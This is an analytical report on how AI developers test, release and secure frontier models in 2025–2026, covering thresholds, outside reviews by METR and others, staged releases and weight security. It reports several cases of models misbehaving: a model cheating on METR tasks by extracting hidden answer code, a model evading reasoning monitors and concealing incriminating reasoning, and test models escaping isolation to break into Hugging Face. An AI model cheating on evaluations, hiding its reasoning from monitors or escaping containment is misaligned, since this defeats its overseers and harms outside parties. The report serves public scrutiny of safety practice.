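Anthropic began testing routinely for dangerous capabilities early on, but with lapses. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it found that its latest tests had finished three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that others weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses had created little risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also widened the range of insiders whose thefts its security didn't have to stop. Both changes are defensible, but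 they moved the rules closer to what the company was able to do, and it is hard to call rules binding when the company can adjust them this way.

Anthropic seems to publish Risk Reports routinely. It released one with version 3.0 and another in August 2026, within its six-month limit. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both its arguments and their limitations. Anthropic also gave a private version to the nonprofit METR, an outside evaluator, to review.

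The Roadmap is too new to judge with much confidence. By April, less than six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of its goals, but these were to launch some research projects and to finish an internal report. It met the harder jailbreak goal almost three months early, despite having expressed only moderate confidence in reaching it. However, Anthropic set each of these goals itself and judged whether it had met them.

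### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic would meet the threshold for AI that automates research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, if computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

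In August, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed in July.

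On November 10, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

This seems to support Karnofsky's argument. Under the old rules, a similar finding would have called for a pause or slowdown, and he had predicted that people would find it easier to be honest once that consequence was removed. Anthropic made its declaration before it had observed the doubling. But METR had said only five days earlier that the company might have crossed the threshold in July, and a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides something important from investors. Either pressure might have been enough to prompt the declaration.

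The declaration did not automatically delay development. Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, including keeping records of all critical development work, using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior, and submitting its Risk Reports to outside review. Anthropic must delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one is demonstrably safer. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

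Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model. Amodei said the release pause will last until the company's misuse filters improve. The plans for the research threshold include no such step, so Anthropic was holding back products without a written commitment to do so, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. This is the best evidence so far that the filters now constrain what the company releases, because it is giving up sales until they improve. Anthropic alone will decide when they are good enough for releases to resume.

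## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Anthropic and other developers struggle to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, because tests for dangerous capabilities rarely give a clear answer. An approaching launch date also puts pressure on the testing and on the people who interpret the results.

### How a test feeds a release decision

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. Testers want a version like this because a refusal doesn't show whether the model was able to do the dangerous task. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The testers gave Sol software tasks and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that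 take a skilled person ten hours.

In interpreting the score, METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made the decision about safeguards and release and explained it in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

Pressure can weaken any of these steps. A developer in a hurry can allow a week for tests that need a month. It can choose tasks that don't closely resemble the danger, or stop trying to get the model's best performance once the score seems low enough. It can refuse to give outside testers the version without guardrails, and it can publish its report late or leave out unfavorable findings.

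METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for anything it published. According to METR, both sides understood that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

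### Rushed tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of the newer o3 had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation is a good reason to spend less time on tests that put thousands of fixed questions to a model, but a poor reason to shorten the slow search for abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

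Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it had made at the Seoul summit. Elon Musk's company xAI also released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the release, and xAI published a report in August.

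A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests. Google said it had tested its model, and an adviser to xAI said the same about Grok 4. But writing up finished tests takes little work compared with running them or delaying a launch. When a company doesn't write them up, the most likely explanation is that few people with influence over the launch were asking for the report.

All three companies have since done better. Google published a report on dangerous capabilities when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a safety report with Grok 4.1 the same month. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, the same day the limited preview began and METR published its own results. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.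 Some governments now legally require part of this reporting.

### Results that settle nothing

Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model may answer questions about a virus correctly and still be of little help to an amateur who has to grow one. More time would not have solved this problem.

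Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, which tests practical laboratory work and not only answers on a screen. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. If a trial finds that an older model gave dangerous help, newer models probably do too, but a finding of no danger is little evidence that newer models are safe.

A different problem with tests of software skills is that models can cheat on them. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cases.

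| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Its conclusion that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is reasonable, but those scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

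Good behavior can also be ambiguous. METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because the company would probably also notice worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Sol already showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

Tests also become less useful once models get nearly everything right, because they can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", Benzinga (2026) reported.

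Anthropic has responded to this uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger. That seems sensible as long as the safeguards are affordable. The same approach is much less effective for persuading governments and competitors, because being unsure whether a model is dangerous is weak evidence for asking a whole industry to slow down.

### The attraction of an easy test

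A developer gains from a test that its models can pass easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A thorough test catches 18 of them and a superficial test catches 6, and neither flags a safe model. With the thorough test, developers must delay or restrict 18 models, and 2 of the 82 that pass are dangerous. With the superficial test, they delay or restrict only 6, but 14 of the 94 that pass are dangerous, or about one in seven. Someone who reads only that a model "passed" can't tell how thorough the test was.

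A team with two weeks to test a model will pick tests it can finish in two weeks, so its testing can be superficial even if nobody is being cynical. People also tend to look harder for mistakes in a result that would delay the launch than in one that would not. Enough of this will bias the results toward release, even if every individual correction is right.

Developers also have reasons to test carefully. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) argues that a good reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, and that safety work lowers the chance of a damaging incident. The paper leaves out the values of employees and leaders, because it is unclear how these affect a company's research priorities and because companies may become more driven by profit. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, so a developer that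 badly underestimates its capabilities risks embarrassment. A company that advertises a model as excellent at programming will also have trouble explaining why it rated the same model mediocre at hacking. These incentives are weak for models that a company uses only internally.

Developers sometimes give their models inconvenient risk ratings. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. But OpenAI had safeguards ready for these risks and could still sell the models, so these ratings don't show what it would do if a high rating prevented a launch.

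### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders who check a developer's reasoning can make weak tests harder to hide. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments in 2026, and in May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things.

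In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

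For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The November work was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

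METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, an index that combines many benchmarks was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of METR's team settled on roughly double, partly because of evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

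A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, but a company could also use that as an excuse to withhold almost any embarrassing fact about its research. METR was at least able to state that redactions had occurred and describe the ones that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic let it publish its main findings about risk. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

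Brinsa also shows why access to private documents is useful. In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, but it left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the acceleration had passed the threshold of two.

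In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that any such arrangement can restrain Anthropic, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR later said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company had denied crossing, which is some evidence of independence. The concern about authority remains, because Anthropic decides what METR may see and could end the arrangement.

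### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss the harm a model can do inside the company long before launch, and that they miss how the company monitors its models, which also affects the danger. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with the access of an employee.

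In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would take part.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
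| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

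Most of these terms give less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

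Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If no record shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI withheld a confirmation and how this limits its conclusions, but not that the system was off. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also makes poorly documented problems harder to report.

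In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

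Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's September promise. That seems right. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But OpenAI's announcement did not mention the promise, so outsiders have little reason to assume that full access is still its goal.

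Even with complete access, assessors would not have enough ways to measure what they find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Apollo tries to address the second problem by testing specific claims, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor can search the records for a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

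### Whether the results change decisions

There is now plenty of evidence that frontier developers test their models, but much less that the results change what they do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Timing alone limits what some of this work can change. METR published its review of the February Risk Report in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. By then the models had been in use for months. A late review can still influence the next model and improve the documentation. In March, METR (2026) examined a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR first reviewed the February 11 version, then received a revised one on March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public version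 to match. The review seems to have improved the report, but it didn't change the model's release.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give developers time to fix problems before publishing them. This is the responsible course for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. The delay would also make it easier to see whether findings lead to fixes, if assessors recorded what the developer changed during that time. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a problem disappeared because of the assessor's finding or through ordinary engineering.

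Anthropic's weapons filters are still the best evidence that tests change decisions. Under the company's if-then policy, an inconclusive test result was enough to trigger this lasting and fairly expensive safeguard.

It is less clear why OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had combined stronger safeguards with a phased release because of uncertainty about the model and a broad jump in its capabilities. But the preview system card says that OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, which had seen the model's capabilities beforehand. The tests may have worried both OpenAI and the government. However, OpenAI was already planning to make the models generally available within weeks, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have held them back if the government hadn't asked.

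## Releasing models in stages

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a limited preview, as it had done seven years earlier with a far weaker model. In 2026 the leading developers repeatedly used staged release for models with strong hacking skills. It is probably the safety practice most compatible with selling a product. How much safety it adds depends on how long access stays restricted and how soon someone else releases an equivalent model.

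### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model in November.

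OpenAI called the staged release an experiment. It wanted to show that AI researchers could think about misuse before publishing, as biologists and security researchers already did. The gaps between releases also gave OpenAI and a few outside partners time to study the model.

Some researchers criticized the experiment because they couldn't check OpenAI's results without the full model, and some of them suspected that the warnings were publicity. Others supported it because they wanted the field to practice caution before anyone had built a really dangerous model. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI withheld its model for nine months, but after about six, people could use the Brown version instead.

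*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time of GPT-2's full release. Staging may have helped, or the model may never have been dangerous enough for it to matter. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because no comparable model was released all at once.

### Restricted releases in 2026

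OpenAI couldn't take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. The leading commercial models now run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so a developer can choose its users and cut them off later.

Anthropic used this control in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It had built the model for general use, but thought the software industry needed time to prepare because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Willison, 2026). Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

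By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organizations but did not yet give the public access because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model and precise enough to allow legitimate work (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic eventually offered the model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Mythos is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards barely reduced performance there. The restriction on Mythos-class models has now lasted eight months, and the restricted version looks more like a permanent product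 tier than a stage in a release.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, set stricter limits for high-risk accounts, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious tasks. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards outside the model are still needed for the requests it doesn't refuse.

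OpenAI released Astra first to organizations in its Daybreak program and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that this was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities first. A few days is not long enough to repair much software, and Anthropic had already found that verifying and patching flaws takes longer than finding them. OpenAI probably did more good by limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with a wider vetted program called Daybreak Blue to follow.

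OpenAI released Astra despite a known weakness in one of its safeguards, having found that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The decision to release it is defensible, but a limited launch does little to test that decision if the monitors miss important failures.

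Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon only briefly. It presented the model partly as a tool for cyber defense and gave selected defenders access from late October, with plans to add trusted partners through its Fairwind Program, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. It also took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), 13 days after the model's announcement. Consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

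Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November pause has no end date because ending it depends on better systems for flagging harmful use. The pause covers only the general release of new models, so the public keeps access to Fable 5.2 and Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted users.

It is hard to say why three rivals adopted such similar practices within a few months. OpenAI and Google may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have responded to the same new danger. Government pressure is a third possibility, since OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at Washington's request.

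### Why a limited launch is easier to accept than a halt

A limited release can earn a developer money from the first day, which halting the product would not. The income may be small at first. For example, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, so its partners could do much of their work for free. But free use can still benefit the developer commercially if large companies come to depend on the product.

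Limited access also has a safety argument that a halt lacks, because people with access can use the model to find flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. An executive can therefore present the restriction as a service to customers, which is easier to justify to a sales department than pure caution.

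Developers can also reverse a limited release more easily than a full one. If something goes wrong with 50 users, the developer can withdraw the model before millions depend on it. A developer that finds no problems has lost only some time. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo an attack that has already happened.

These advantages change how much evidence a developer needs before it acts. In the invented example used earlier for Anthropic's thresholds, a pause with a burden of 80 that prevented a harm of 100 was worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded 80%. Suppose a limited release has a burden of 10 but prevents only half the harm, or 50. It is then worthwhile at any probability above

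$$\frac{10}{50} = 20\%.$$

Staging can therefore be a sensible response to an ambiguous test result that would never justify a halt. In Lewin's terms, it lowers the restraint on acting cautiously. But staging gives the developer less protection than a pause, and it may be the wrong choice if the danger is nearly certain. With these numbers, a pause would be better only if the probability exceeded 140%, which is impossible. If the harm were much larger, a pause would be better at a high probability.

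### Lost sales and open-weight rivals

Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI was under pressure too. When Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

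Investors don't always punish a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause. One rise in the share price is weak evidence, though, and a pause does the least commercial harm just after a strong launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and it beat OpenAI's and Google's models on most of the tests in Anthropic's own comparison. Investors' tolerance will be better tested if a rival overtakes Fable while the filters still aren't ready.

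Open-weight models limit what any delay can achieve, because their developers can't restrict or recall them after release. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, attackers can use the open-weight model instead and avoid vetting.

If a developer restricts a model for a time $d$, and an equivalent without safeguards appears after a time $g$, defenders get a head start of at most

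$$\min(d, g).$$

Google's own schedule set the limit for Carbon at 13 days, but the limit for Mythos is more likely to be $g$. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without protection against misuse. After that, keeping Mythos restricted would still deny attackers one tool, but they would have others. The developer has some control over how soon an equivalent appears. Some companies train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so keeping a model from the public might slow them down.

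### Defenders without access

In July, while investigating a break-in, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial models. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. The attack had come from OpenAI models that the company had been testing with reduced safeguards. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

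Guardrails on public models caused this problem, not a limited release, but both create the same difficulty for anyone outside the vetted group. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a victim from an attacker, since both may submit the same commands.

Anthropic concedes much of the complaint. It expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, which is at most about one in a thousand of those. But Anthropic chose members whose software many others rely on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also sells a security product based on its public models and shares its flaw-finding tools with trusted teams on request.

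Both companies are now expanding access by checking who the user is. Security teams can apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI is widening Daybreak. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend". Vetting provides information that a filter lacks, so it works well for a large company with a security department. It helps much less if a small company discovers a break-in on a Sunday and has never applied. Data retention can be another obstacle, because Anthropic by default keeps data from users of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although it exempts some existing customers.

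### Stages inside the company

A model can do harm before customers have access to it, so developers have begun to phase in internal use as well. OpenAI's November account of its safeguards covers three stages of a model's life. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
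| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organizations use it | Alignment training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The safety reviews between these stages cover the safeguards as well as the model. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' programming sessions to see how the model would behave in them. For Astra, OpenAI described this evaluation as "blocking", meaning that staff can't use a model that fails it.

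Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders are gatekeepers in Lewin's sense, but they are also responsible for revenue, and the review is only effective if they are willing to block a release.

OpenAI has reversed an internal stage at least once. It gave some employees limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. As OpenAI recounts in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Here staging found a problem that testing had missed, and the company acted on it. However, no customers were waiting for the model, so the pause was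 much cheaper than a delayed launch would have been. (OpenAI's pauses in training that year were more expensive.)

A company that withholds a model from the public gives up sales, but its staff can still use the model to write code and build the next one. That makes a limited launch easier for the company to accept, but the risks of internal use remain unless the company limits that use separately. Anthropic is trying to do so by waiting before it lets new models assist its research.

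## Security at AI developers before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

Restricting who may use a model does little good if somebody steals it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests and pass it on, and the developer can't recall it. Developers' security standards mostly addressed this kind of theft. In July 2026, however, the danger came from OpenAI's own models, which escaped during a test.

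### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which ranks protection by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
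| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Each step up the scale multiplies the attacker's budget by ten or a hundred. A company can reach the lower levels with the precautions that any careful technology firm takes, but the upper levels conflict with the way AI companies work. Researchers need to load the weights onto many machines every day, and each machine and each researcher gives an attacker another way in. RAND thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

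### What Anthropic's security standard achieved

ASL-3, the standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025, covered security as well as the weapons filters. The security measures were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and state programs that attack many companies at once, but not a state that singles out Anthropic. That puts them near RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, and the most distinctive was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights.

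Limiting how fast data can be sent out works because model weights are very large. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to steal a one-terabyte model. At a megabyte per second, the theft takes almost 12 days, and somebody has a fair chance of noticing.

Karnofsky believes the standard made Anthropic build up its security staff and skills faster, which he considers good. It also concentrated effort on a few measures that seemed especially important for protecting weights, above all the limit on outgoing data, which he calls a reasonable bet. But he worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attacks.

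This differs from decoupling because the work was real. A public standard on weight theft rewards measures that plainly make weights harder to steal. People outside the company cannot see an engineer remove an old password or close an unused account, and no single task of this kind determines whether the company meets the standard. Routine work can therefore get less priority even when everyone is sincere.

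Anthropic also narrowed the standard's scope on May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3. The earlier text required protection against theft by the company's own employees, except insiders working for a state. The revised text also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. They may be a large share of the technical staff at an AI developer.

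One defense of the change is that it cleared up a real confusion. According to Karnofsky, some colleagues thought the goal was to stop even skilled employees with authorized access, while others had always assumed a lower standard. He considers the higher standard unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the lower one even without the limit on outgoing data. If so, the measure that took the most effort wasn't needed to pass, which makes the change look worse in one way. RAND includes insiders in SL3, so Anthropic was no longer claiming that level in full. The lower standard may have been the right one for 2025, but Anthropic settled on it at the last moment, when it could already see what it would achieve.

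### Why the strongest protection became a recommendation

Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated protection against the most capable states only as a recommendation for the industry as a whole. Karnofsky could see only two ways to reach that level of security in the roughly two years that seemed available. Anthropic could pause development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by releasing its models only in very limited settings.

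There is also a reason to doubt that one company's sacrifice would have achieved much. A state that wants a powerful model doesn't need Anthropic's in particular. If $n$ developers have comparable models and a thief has a chance $p$ of robbing each one, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one model is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With four developers and an invented $p$ of 50%, the thief succeeds 94% of the time. If one developer cuts its $p$ to 10%, the thief's success rate falls only to 89%, but if all four do, it falls to 34%. A developer acting alone would therefore spend heavily to lower that rate by five points.

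The calculation leaves out a developer's self-interested reasons for good security. Stolen weights may help a rival, and a theft would be embarrassing. Those reasons probably justify a lot of spending, but not a pause of several years. A recommendation doesn't solve this problem, because every other developer faces the same tradeoff.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The chronology below draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

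| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn what this meant |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | The models' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team opened an incident, made repairs and let testing resume |
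| July 19–21 | A new alert led staff to the intrusion | Stopped the tests, notified Hugging Face and went public |
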